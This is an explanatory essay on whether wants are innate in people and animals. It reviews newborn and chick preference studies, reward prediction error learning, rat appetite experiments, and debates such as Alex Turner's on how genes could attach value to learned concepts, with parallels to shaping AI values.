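The evidence for compassion is much weaker than the evidence for hunger. No known hormone deficiency removes compassion the way a lack of leptin removes restraint in eating, and no injection restores it. The patient's generosity under stimulation could come from concern for others, weaker self-control or less interest in money. A convincing test would have to separate these explanations, for example by checking whether the patient gave more only to people in need.

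The human result most relevant to status is probably the shame that Parvizi's patient felt, since shame usually concerns how one looks to others. But avoiding shame is different from wanting to outrank people, and this was one person. Human status also often depends on skill, wealth or reputation, which experiments on fighting mice can't reproduce. Everyone grows up among people who reward kindness and success, so researchers can't test people who lack that experience, as they can test sticklebacks that have never seen a red belly. A drive for status or compassion may well be innate, but nobody has yet isolated one in people by changing a single cause.

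## What do newborns and infants prefer before they can have learned it?

Nobody can raise a child without any experience of kindness or success, but a newborn has had very little time to learn about either. Psychologists therefore test infants in their first hours, days and months to see what they swallow, listen to, look at and reach for. The results are easy to misread. When a study finds that a newborn does something useful, Byrnes suggests checking whether the infant really does it, whether the infant could have learned it since birth or in the womb, and which part of the brain produces it. The brain region matters because his hypothesis allows unlearned abilities in the brainstem but not in the cortex.

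Whether newborns can imitate adults is still disputed. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. This suggested that babies are born able to match a face they can see to movements of their own face, which they can't see. Byrnes found two widely respected books that treat newborn imitation as a solid fact. But newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the movement may be a general response to anything interesting. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported testing 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks. They compared the infants' responses to each gesture with their responses to a full set of other things to watch, and found no imitation. Meltzoff and others dispute how the team ran and analysed the tests.

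### Sweet, bitter and carrot

In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of flavoured liquid on the tongues of newborns before their first feed. Sweet drops relaxed their faces and made them lick and suck, while bitter drops made them gape and grimace. Other laboratories have seen similar responses. Steiner also saw these responses in infants born without most of the forebrain, so the brainstem seems to be enough to produce them.

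Learning is harder to rule out because a fetus swallows the fluid around it, which contains sugar. But a fetus gets nearly all its nutrition through the umbilical cord, whatever it tastes, so it probably couldn't learn that sweet things are nourishing. It is even less likely to learn that bitter things may be poisonous. Both tastes are good proxy cues, since sweet foods usually contain sugar and many plant toxins are bitter. The liking for sweetness is probably the clearest innate drive found in newborns.

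A baby can be born with a preference for a particular flavour that it learned in the womb. In a 2001 study by Julie Mennella and colleagues, some women drank carrot juice several days a week late in pregnancy, while others drank water. Months later, when the babies first tried cereal made with carrot juice, those whose mothers had drunk the juice in pregnancy made fewer unhappy faces at it than at plain cereal. French researchers found that babies whose mothers had eaten anise during pregnancy were attracted to its smell within hours of birth, while other babies were indifferent or turned away.

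A preference that is absent at birth may still be innate. Newborns are mostly indifferent to salt, and begin to prefer salty water to plain water at about four months. This change could come from something they have eaten or from their taste system maturing.

### The mother's voice

Newborns will change how they suck to hear their own mother's voice. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies, all less than three days old, a dummy connected to a tape player. For some of them, longer pauses between bursts of sucking turned on a recording of their own mother reading a children's story, and shorter pauses turned on a recording of another baby's mother. For the rest it was the other way round. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses toward the length that played their own mother's voice.

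As with the mice that learned to operate a device in order to fight, the learning shows that the baby found the voice rewarding. Yet no gene could specify how one particular woman sounds. The babies had spent little time with their mothers since birth, so they had probably been hearing the voice for weeks before birth. DeCasper and Melanie Spence tested this in 1986 by asking women to read one passage aloud every day in the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns later sucked in whichever pattern played that passage rather than an unfamiliar one, even when a stranger was reading it. Newborns show no such preference for their father's voice, though many have heard it since birth.

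What genes contribute to this preference may be no more than a tendency to find familiar voices rewarding, or perhaps familiar sounds in general.

Infants also prefer the high, melodic way in which many adults talk to babies. This finding has been replicated better than almost any other in the field. ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments across many laboratories, confirmed it in a study by 67 laboratories (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*). But the recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up with that language showed a stronger preference than others, so at least part of the preference's strength depends on what a child has been hearing.

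### Faces in the first hour

A fetus can hear and taste but sees almost nothing, so vision is a better place to look for unlearned preferences. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies who had not yet seen a real face, at a median age of nine minutes. They moved a simple drawing of a face slowly past each baby and measured how far the baby turned its eyes and head to follow it. The babies followed the face further than they followed a blank outline or either of two drawings with the same features scrambled.

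Most psychologists ignored this result for over a decade. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment, then tried again in a second maternity hospital. They too found that babies in their first hour followed faces further, and that both the features and their arrangement made some difference.

Early preferences for faces have more than one origin. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* notes that within days, newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's. They can only have learned this preference since birth. In 2005 F. Z. Sai found that newborns recognised their mother's face only if she had been talking to them. Her voice, which they had learned in the womb, apparently helped them learn her face.

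The unlearned preference seems to be for something much cruder than a face. Three dark blobs in a triangle, two above and one below, are enough to attract a newborn. Some psychologists think newborns simply prefer patterns with more in the top half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, doubt that any single visual property explains the preference. Newborns distinguish an upright face-like pattern from the same pattern upside down, though both contain the same amount of fine and coarse detail. Recordings of newborns' brain activity don't show a general bias towards top-heavy patterns. Newborns are also sensitive to whether the features are darker than the background, to their symmetry, and to the shape of the head's outline. An explanation based only on general visual biases would need several, and together they would amount to something rather like a face detector.

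### Chicks that had seen nothing

Researchers can't keep a human baby in the dark from birth to rule out learning, but they can keep newly hatched chicks, which walk and see well within hours, in complete darkness until the test. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes chicks that had never seen any face but still preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled versions matched for colour and detail. A detector that evolved for recognising hens evidently responds to human faces too. Tortoises that have never seen a face show a similar preference.

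Chicks also respond to the way animals move. The usual test shows only a few bright dots attached to the joints and body of a walking animal. Human adults recognize the animal at once from the dots' movement. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched and raised chicks in darkness, then showed them such dots. The chicks approached the dots that moved like an animal, whether that animal was a hen or a potential predator, a cat.

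That mistake probably does little harm in nature, because the first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother. The detector only has to guide the chick to the right animal. The chick can then learn the animal's particular features through filial imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to what it follows early in life. Approaching something is also better evidence of a motive than looking at it, because the chick has to move toward it.

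*I like the way you move* recounts that the chick results prompted a search for the same bias in people. In 2008 Francesca Simion and colleagues showed two-day-old babies moving dots that represented a walking hen, an animal few of them could have seen before. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that the babies preferred the walking hen to the motion of a rigid object and to the same hen upside down. They showed no preference between the hen and a set of dots with the same individual movements in scrambled positions. Human newborns may therefore respond to how each dot moves without seeing an animal in the dots.

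*Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* (Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues, 2007) reports a result that points the opposite way. Babies who were shown pairs of moving dots looked longer at the dot that moved unlike a living thing. The researchers suggest that the unnatural movement violated the babies' expectations, which would mean that newborns are attuned to natural movement after all. That may be right, but if longer looks at either kind of movement count as evidence for the same ability, almost no result could count against it. McMillan and colleagues note that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that infant experiments rarely distinguish between these. Human babies probably do have some unlearned bias towards animal-like movement, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for faces, or for chicks.

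### A crude detector and a cortex that learns

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that two mechanisms, Conspec and Conlearn, explain how an infant who first responds to three blobs arranged like a face comes to recognise individual people. Conspec is a crude detector beneath the cortex that turns the baby's eyes and head towards anything like a face at the edge of its view. As a result, the baby spends much of its waking time with real faces in the centre of its view. Conlearn, in the cortex, isn't specialised for faces at first, but it learns from whatever the baby looks at. After some weeks it can distinguish one person from another and takes over from Conspec.

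The model explains why babies gradually lose interest in static, schematic faces over the first few months. By five months, they prefer moving faces with more detail. In Morton and Johnson's original version, Conspec works only at the start of life. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a later version in which Conspec stays active throughout life.

Under this design, genes also need to specify only a rough pattern and a tendency to turn towards it. Arcaro and colleagues' account of their face-deprived monkeys describes the second half of this process, in which face patches form because infants keep looking straight at faces. They doubt that the initial tendency to turn towards faces is innate, since their deprived monkeys took little interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara interpret the experiment differently. They note that the normally raised monkeys were drawn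 to faces before they had any face patches, as they would be if they had a separate early detector. They suggest that a long period without faces might have damaged that detector or its effects in the deprived monkeys.

The detector's location is the weak point of this account. One reason to place it below the cortex is that newborns who watch with only one eye prefer face-like patterns in the outer half of that eye's view but not in the inner half. The superior colliculus, the visual centre in the brainstem, receives stronger signals from the outer half. The cortex also has little control over a newborn's eye and head movements. In monkeys, cells in the superior colliculus respond more to faces than to other objects within 50 milliseconds, well before the face patches in the cortex react.

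Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) shut down the main relay from the eye to the cortex in monkeys, and nearly all the visual responses in the superior colliculus disappeared, including those to faces (*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*). The signal had been reaching the colliculus through the early visual cortex. This counts against the idea of a face detector that works without the cortex, although a newborn's brain may be wired differently from an experienced monkey's. In other recordings, cells in the colliculus responded as strongly to upside-down face-like patterns as to upright ones, so they may not be detecting faces as such.

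There is also some evidence of activity in the cortex itself. In babies one to four days old, scalp electrodes have picked up a response specific to face-like patterns, and the researchers traced part of it to the cortex. But scalp recordings give only an approximate location. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, also describe the evidence for face-selective responses below four months as mixed. Results from chicks are more precise because Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues recorded single cells in young chicks that had never seen a face. Cells in a forebrain area that handles complex information, part of the bird's counterpart of the cortex, responded strongly to the triangle of blobs and much less when it was upside down or lopsided.

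This comes close to contradicting Byrnes's hypothesis, but these cells may only be relaying a signal from a detector somewhere else. In the recordings, the response to a face begins very soon after the picture appears, which Kobylkov and Vallortigara take as a hint that the detection happens earlier, below the cortex. They don't know where, but their leading candidate is the amygdala, much of which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. So there is good evidence that chicks and human babies are born with a face detector, but the evidence that it is where his hypothesis requires it to be is rather poor.

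### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants care how others behave before anyone could have taught them morals. A liking for faces wouldn't by itself make them care. Infants watched a character with eyes try and fail to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. An experimenter then offered each infant the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

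One objection was that the climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the character that went with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against a preference for helping and concluded that infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, not on the bouncing. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the experiment, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

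ManyBabies then repeated the test, with Hamlin among the researchers. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results from 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months and could use the data from 567. Of the infants who saw the hill scene, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw the same pushes applied to an object that never moved by itself, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split. McMillan and colleagues point out that the failure might reflect this particular test, or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than an absence of the preference, though the original claim rested on this test.

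Some experiments that measure looking rather than reaching still give positive results. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants watched videos at home in which one puppet returned a bear's lost ball and another ran off with it. When both puppets reappeared, 22 of 24 infants looked more at the helper. The preference was fragile, since only 27 of 48 infants looked more at the more helpful puppet when one of the two acted out of character once in five times. The infants were also 11 months old, so they had already had ample time to learn that helpful people are worth watching.

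*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested babies who had had only about five days to learn. They saw two looping animations side by side. In one, a grey ball tried to get up a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. On average, the babies looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds and the hindering scene for 30.1. Fourteen of 18 looked longer at helping, as did 14 of 18 new babies in a repeat. If babies chose at random, a combined split at least as uneven as 28 of 36 would occur about once in 800 tries. In a simpler pair of animations, one ball approached or avoided another, and 14 of 18 babies looked longer at the approach.

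| Experiment | Age | What the researchers measured | Share favouring the helper or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 and 10 months | Which character the infant reached for | 26 of 28 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | Which character the infant reached for | 16 of 32 |
| ManyBabies 4 | 5½–10½ months | Which character the infant reached for | 49% |
| Woo and colleagues | 11 months | Which character the infant looked at afterwards | 22 of 24 |
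| Geraci and colleagues | 5 days | Which event the infant looked at | 28 of 36 |

The newborn result and the ManyBabies result don't strictly conflict, because a baby could find helping more interesting to watch without preferring the one who helps. But if people are born with a preference for helpers, a test of several hundred infants at six months should detect it, unless the preference fades for a while, as the interest in schematic faces does.

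In the newborn study, the babies showed no overall preference when the first ball was an inert object, which suggests that they weren't just responding to upward movement. But in the first minute of that version they looked much longer at the downward push (22.8 seconds against 12.9), so the physical display did affect where they looked. Geraci and colleagues couldn't repeat this version with the second group because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. All the babies came from one Italian hospital.

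Learning is an unlikely explanation, because babies this age sleep much of the time and see poorly at a distance, as Hamlin notes in UBC's *Kindness counts*. The more serious doubt is whether they preferred help itself. When one ball pushes another the way it already seemed to be trying to go, the two balls' movements match, and newborns may like matching movements without any notion of help. Geraci and colleagues say that their results can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that areas of visual cortex may detect such interactions from birth, which would count against Byrnes's view, but nobody has recorded brain activity during the test.

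### Snakes and spiders

Fear of snakes and spiders may be innate, since it is common even in places where hardly anyone meets a dangerous one. David Rakison and Jaime Derringer reported in 2008 that five-month-olds looked longer at a simple drawing of a spider than at drawings with the same parts rearranged. In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. Few infants have had a bad experience with either animal by that age.

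None of this shows that the infants were afraid. Pupils widen with interest as well as alarm. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed infants silent films of snakes and other animals, and the infants looked no longer at the snakes. When a snake film played alongside a film of another animal, the infants looked longer at the snake if they heard a frightened voice than if they heard a happy one. Cat Thrasher and LoBue later measured the heart rates of infants aged six to nine months as they watched similar films. Fear usually speeds up the heart, but the infants' hearts beat slowest during the snake films, especially with a frightened voice. A slowing heart is a normal sign of attention. The infants also startled less at loud noises when a snake film played with a frightened voice, whereas frightened people usually startle more.

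Some animals have fears they didn't learn. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, and *Origins of Knowledge* describes how a pair of eye-like spots can make a chicken freeze as if it faced a predator. Infants who see a snake don't react this way. They may have inherited a proxy cue for snakes, perhaps a long, coiled shape, that makes them watch closely and notice how the adults around them react. A child who then hears a parent scream could become afraid of snakes very quickly, but the fear itself would be learned.

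## How do innate rewards produce learned wants?

A child who becomes afraid of snakes after hearing a parent scream has attached an existing reaction to a new object. Wants can form in much the same way. Babies are born liking sweetness, and some grow up to want a particular brand of chocolate, a trip to the shop that sells it and the money to pay for it. The leading explanation is that the brain estimates how much reward each situation will lead to and corrects the estimate when the outcome is better or worse than expected.

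### Learning from surprise

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose a tone always sounds just before a squirt of juice. If V is the value the animal has learned for the tone and r is the reward that follows, then

error = r − V

new V = V + α × error

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. In this example the juice is worth 10, α is 0.5, and no juice comes on the last two trials:

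| Trial | Value of the tone before | Reward | Error | Value of the tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | +1.25 | 9.38 |
| 5 (no juice) | 9.38 | 0 | −9.38 | 4.69 |
| 6 (no juice) | 4.69 | 0 | −4.69 | 2.34 |

Most of the learning happens early, because the juice soon stops being a surprise. Genes need to supply only the reward for juice and the rule for updating, and the animal could learn the same thing about a bell or a flash of light.

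A fuller version of the rule works from moment to moment:

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value of the current situation and V(next) is the value of the next one. The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. After trial 4, an unexpected tone raises the value from 0 to about 9, which produces an error before any juice arrives. A light that regularly comes before the tone can then gain value too.

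Some dopamine neurons seem to signal this error. Wolfram Schultz recorded them in monkeys and found that they fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a cue predicts the juice, they fire at the cue instead and hardly respond to the juice. If the juice doesn't come, their firing drops when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the moment-to-moment rule predicts this pattern.

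Later work found that dopamine carries more than one signal, at least in fruit flies. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) describes mice that learned, while short of both food and water, that one tone signalled food and another signalled water. When the researchers then deprived them of only one overnight, the dopamine response to each tone also depended on whether the mice lacked food or water, so a single stored value for each tone can't explain the response.

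### One signal, many flavours

Sweetness is a proxy cue for sugar, but mice also detect sugar after swallowing it. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked a necessary protein. With experience, these mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water, and drinking it released dopamine in their striatum. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, they never developed a preference for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener that ordinary mice liked.

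A mouse can learn to associate the signal from its gut with whatever it noticed beforehand, such as a flavour or a place. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that couldn't taste sweetness got sugar on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other. Two control groups later chose the sugar side 70% and 79% of the time, while mice that had lost one type of hypothalamic neuron chose it 50% of the time. Only one of the two comparisons was statistically significant. If the result holds, it fits Byrnes's view that reward signals depend on the hypothalamus.

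Fat has a similar effect. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice given a choice between an artificial sweetener and a fat emulsion preferred the sweetener at first, but within 48 hours drank almost only the fat. They also came to prefer fat to sugar with the same number of calories, so calories alone don't explain the preference.

Researchers still disagree about what the body detects in sugar. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice strongly preferred a flavour paired with glucose infused into the stomach to one paired with a similar molecule they could not metabolise. This suggests that the reward depends on metabolising the sugar. But *Sweet Taste Is Complex* notes that some sugars the body can't metabolise also activate the nerve cells that carry the gut's signal to the brain. Silencing those cells stops mice from learning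 to prefer sugar but leaves their liking for sweet tastes intact, so the innate liking and the learned preference use different circuits.

A signal of this kind could partly explain why the woman in the first section wants lentil soup, since the soup is nourishing whatever spices the café uses.

### Money

Money can gain value from the things it buys, even though it has no taste or nutritional value. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its effect from another cue that already predicts a reward. Suppose sweets are worth 10 to a child and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A coin that buys the sweets is then worth 9, and a chore that earns the coin is worth 8.1. Because money also buys things other than food, it should keep its value when its owner is full, unlike a cue that predicts only food.

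The arithmetic doesn't explain how a child can want a coin after simply hearing what it will buy, without dozens of trials. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt, a goal that comes from innate drives together with learned content but is not itself an innate drive. Because the hypothalamus has no concept of debt, the brain also needs some way to connect the hypothalamus's rewards with abstract ideas.

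### Taste goes with sickness

The update rule would let an animal learn any connection equally well, but John Garcia's rats connected illness with taste much more readily than with sights or sounds. Garcia's work on this began when rats in his radiation experiments started avoiding water from the plastic bottles in the chambers, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook.

In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling compared what rats learn from illness and from pain. They gave the rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click at every lick. Some rats then got an electric shock, and others became ill from radiation or a toxin. Afterwards the researchers tested the flavour separately from the light and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click. The shocked rats did the opposite.

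In the rule, α is large when taste is paired with sickness and close to zero when taste is paired with shock. This bias is probably innate. Adult rats might have learned it from weeks of eating, but in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan reported a similar bias in rats only a day old, using the texture of a surface in place of the light and click.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The simple rule gives a negative value to a cue that has only ever come before something nasty, and that value should stay negative until the animal has better experiences. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from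 the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state they had never experienced. The next day the lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared and within seconds were sniffing and nibbling it, though they had found salt that strong disgusting every time they had tasted it. They still ignored a lever that predicted nothing, and they were no keener than before on one that predicted sugar, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Once their salt levels recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

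Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that the brain recalculates a cue's value according to the state of the body. One form of their equation is

value = (r + log κ) + γ × V(next),

where r is the reward the animal has learned to expect and κ represents its current state. In the state in which it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so nothing changes. If r is −5 and salt deficiency raises log κ to 8, then a cue with nothing further to predict goes from −5 to +3.

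The equation allows the value to change sign, but it doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive. The rats must have remembered the link they had learned between this lever and a salty taste, and their brains must already have had a rule that salty tastes are good when the body lacks salt. That rule was very probably innate, since the rats had never had a chance to learn it.

Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in the rats' dopamine system and think it helped transform the cue. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when the animal was short of it. Dopamine's role in this want is therefore unclear.

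### Rats that had to learn to seek water

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes a 2002 study by Mark Changizi and colleagues in which young rats deprived of food looked for it only if they had already eaten while deprived. The same was true of water, even though thirst might seem at least as likely as salt appetite to work without practice.

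*The Acquisition of an Appetite* found that young rats kept from becoming dehydrated were older when they began to seek water in response to dehydration, but a single pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to teach them. Rats normally get this experience after weaning, when they start to eat dry food. Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, tested which part of the experience matters. They found that the rats had to have started drinking while dehydrated, and that experience of dehydration or water alone was not enough. In a later test, the rats that had done this drank more of their water early, though not more in total.

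Dehydrated two-day-old rats swallow more of the water put in their mouths than hydrated ones do. So detecting dehydration and swallowing in response are innate, and the reward from water probably is too. But nearly every rat learns to look for water when dehydrated. Even the quick relief from drinking, long before the body has absorbed the water, seems to be learned. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026), animals drank without becoming rehydrated. At first, drinking quieted the neurons that promote thirst, but the effect faded with repetition.

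These findings don't contradict the salt experiment, because its rats did not have to search for anything. Byrnes makes a similar comparison with adult rats in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. While hungry, the rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

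Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem has innate rules for both salt and water but gets only crude predictions of what is about to happen, which fade quickly as the outcome gets further away. The salt arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, whereas the rats that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He cites a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the food lever often but did not go on to open the flap. The flap may have smelled of food, which could explain the result, but a later experiment also found that responses to nearer outcomes depended less on previous experience.

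### When the reward stops

Balleine's full rats kept working for food they would not go and eat. Burton and Balleine explain that a rat doesn't immediately cut back on pressing a lever for food when it is full, or when the food has been made repulsive by pairing it with illness. The rat first has to taste the food again in its new condition. Byrnes retells a similar experience that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he still wanted watermelon, although he had stopped liking it, and set off to find more. He felt nausea only when he saw the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth.

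With enough practice, an action can also become a habit, which a situation triggers without any estimate of the action's outcome. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, rats chose between water and cocaine. Letting them drink water for an hour beforehand should have made it less attractive, but this shifted their choices much more after they had practised choosing after drinking. They may have been choosing out of habit until they learned to take their thirst into account.

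A habit is not quite a want. Someone who flicks a light switch out of habit during a power cut wouldn't go to any trouble to reach it. Testing whether an animal will learn something new to get an outcome showed that male mice want to fight, and the same test would distinguish habits from wants.

A learned want can also return after it seems to have gone. Under the update rule, a cue's value falls towards zero when the reward stops, as it did on trials 5 and 6. But Nutrition Insight's *Satiety can prompt a desire to eat more, researchers find* describes rats that learned to press a lever for treats while full, then stopped pressing while hungry, when the treats no longer came. When they were full again, they resumed pressing. The original learning had survived and was tied to the bodily state in which it took place. A change of state alone did not cause the relapse, since the researchers found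 none in rats that had both learned and stopped while hungry.

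## How can genes attach value to something the brain has yet to learn?

The rats that suddenly wanted salt had learned to connect a lever with a taste, and they had probably inherited a rule about the taste. Genes can supply such a rule because salt activates particular cells on the tongue, and their signals reach much the same part of the brainstem in every rat. Caring about one's family is harder to explain. A woman who hears that her brother has lost his job feels bad for him, although nothing has hurt her. Her idea of her brother depends on connections that formed in her cortex as she grew up. If the cortex learns from scratch, any of many cells could have come to represent him, so genes couldn't have guided a nerve fibre from a reward circuit in the hypothalamus to the right ones.

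Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). In his view, learned concepts are like unlabelled entries in a huge database, and the steering subsystem has no list of what they mean. He acknowledges that the problem may be unsolvable, and that he would then have to give up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

### Turner's argument

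In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes face the same difficulty as AI developers. Developers who want an AI to value trees might like to write a program that looks inside the AI, counts the trees it believes exist and rewards a higher count. But before training the AI has no concept of a tree, and the developers can't predict which of its units will represent one. Turner inferred that genes likewise can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. He drew the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner, falling for a scam or having lower status than someone else.

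Turner accepts that genes help shape every adult concept, much as developers shape an AI by choosing its training method and data. He also accepts that genes can use direct sensory signals. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and produces a reward signal. He thinks the argument could hold even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, though the argument is simplest if it does.

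He concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Genes overcame the obstacle in a way that AI developers could copy.
2. Genes overcame it in a way that AI developers can't copy.
3. Genes can't directly address most of the concepts that matter in human thinking.

Turner favours the third option. If he is right, people come to care about fairly predictable things, such as family, dogs and food, through simple rewards and learning, and developers might be able to guide an AI's values by similar means. The options can overlap, since genes might attach value directly to a few concepts but not to most.

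He first gave a less than 4% chance that evolution had built a circuit to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave about an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Kuo's account of the pecking chick and Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. This was a weak reason, because Kuo's account, even if correct, shows only that pecking has a developmental history, and a circuit that detected thoughts about family would have one too.

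One could reply to Turner that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, so a circuit could find the concept of a person by its position. Turner answers that people blind from birth have differently organised brains and still care about others. This answer is less decisive than he thinks, because the scans described earlier found a face-selective response in about the same part of the cortex in blind and sighted people. A better answer is that the position would have to be very precise. Byrnes thinks most people's concept of death might form within a millimetre of the same spot, but not in the same neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so a fibre that reached the right spot could still pick up many unrelated thoughts.

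### Matching by example

A commenter on Turner's post suggested that genes could store examples of a thing and leave the brain to find the matching concept. For example, genes might encode ten crude pictures of trees. Once the brain matured, it could run through the pictures and connect the reward system to whichever neuron responded most strongly. The pictures would only need to distinguish the tree neuron from the others, not define a tree exactly. The commenter thought this could work even for death, which genes could represent as something that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Cultures have different ideas of death, but even people who believe in ghosts agree that the dead can do much less than the living.

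Turner objected that many of these clues are also learned concepts, so genes would first need a way to locate them. Another critic pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. A dislike of death may not need its own genes. Evolution can't have prepared people for having an arm turned into a balloon animal, but most people would hate it because it would interfere with so much else that they want.

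Family is easier to specify by example. Genes could build a face detector and attach reward to the face a child sees most often in its first years, or to people who smell like the child. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but not that it would amount to finding the concept of a family. These rewards might still produce much of the behaviour. Rewarding the most familiar face would also attach adopted children to their adoptive parents, as usually happens.

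The commenter who proposed the tree pictures prefers Turner's second option. The method might work in people and in current AI systems, but it could fail in a far more capable AI whose concepts didn't match human ones.

### Signals from inside the body

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks Turner overlooked how much evolution had built before the cortex existed. Even organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger by regulating their own chemistry. Kulveit argues that older control systems already contained goals, so evolution only had to connect the cortex to those systems and didn't have to locate goals within the cortex.

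Genes can attach value to learned concepts through interoception, the brain's sense of the body's internal state, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. The cortex learns to predict these signals along with sights and sounds. When a person sees a man with a knife, the cortex recognises the danger, the body releases stress hormones, the heart speeds up and the cortex registers the change. Later, just imagining the man can start the same reaction. Learning ties the concept of danger to the body's reaction as the concept forms, so nothing has to search the cortex for it. Kulveit similarly describes hunger as a fixed expectation of not being hungry, which the brain acts to fulfil, learning about food in the process.

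He says anyone can check this by thinking about a dangerous person and noticing their own body's reaction. But the reaction shows only that the thought and the body have become connected, which the rival proposals also predict. Turner reasonably asked what evidence there was that genes can reach abstract concepts this way, and didn't see how it would make love for family easier to explain. Touch might be part of the answer, since mice rely heavily on it to detect company, but no organ in the woman's body measures how her brother is doing.

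### A cue that trains its replacement

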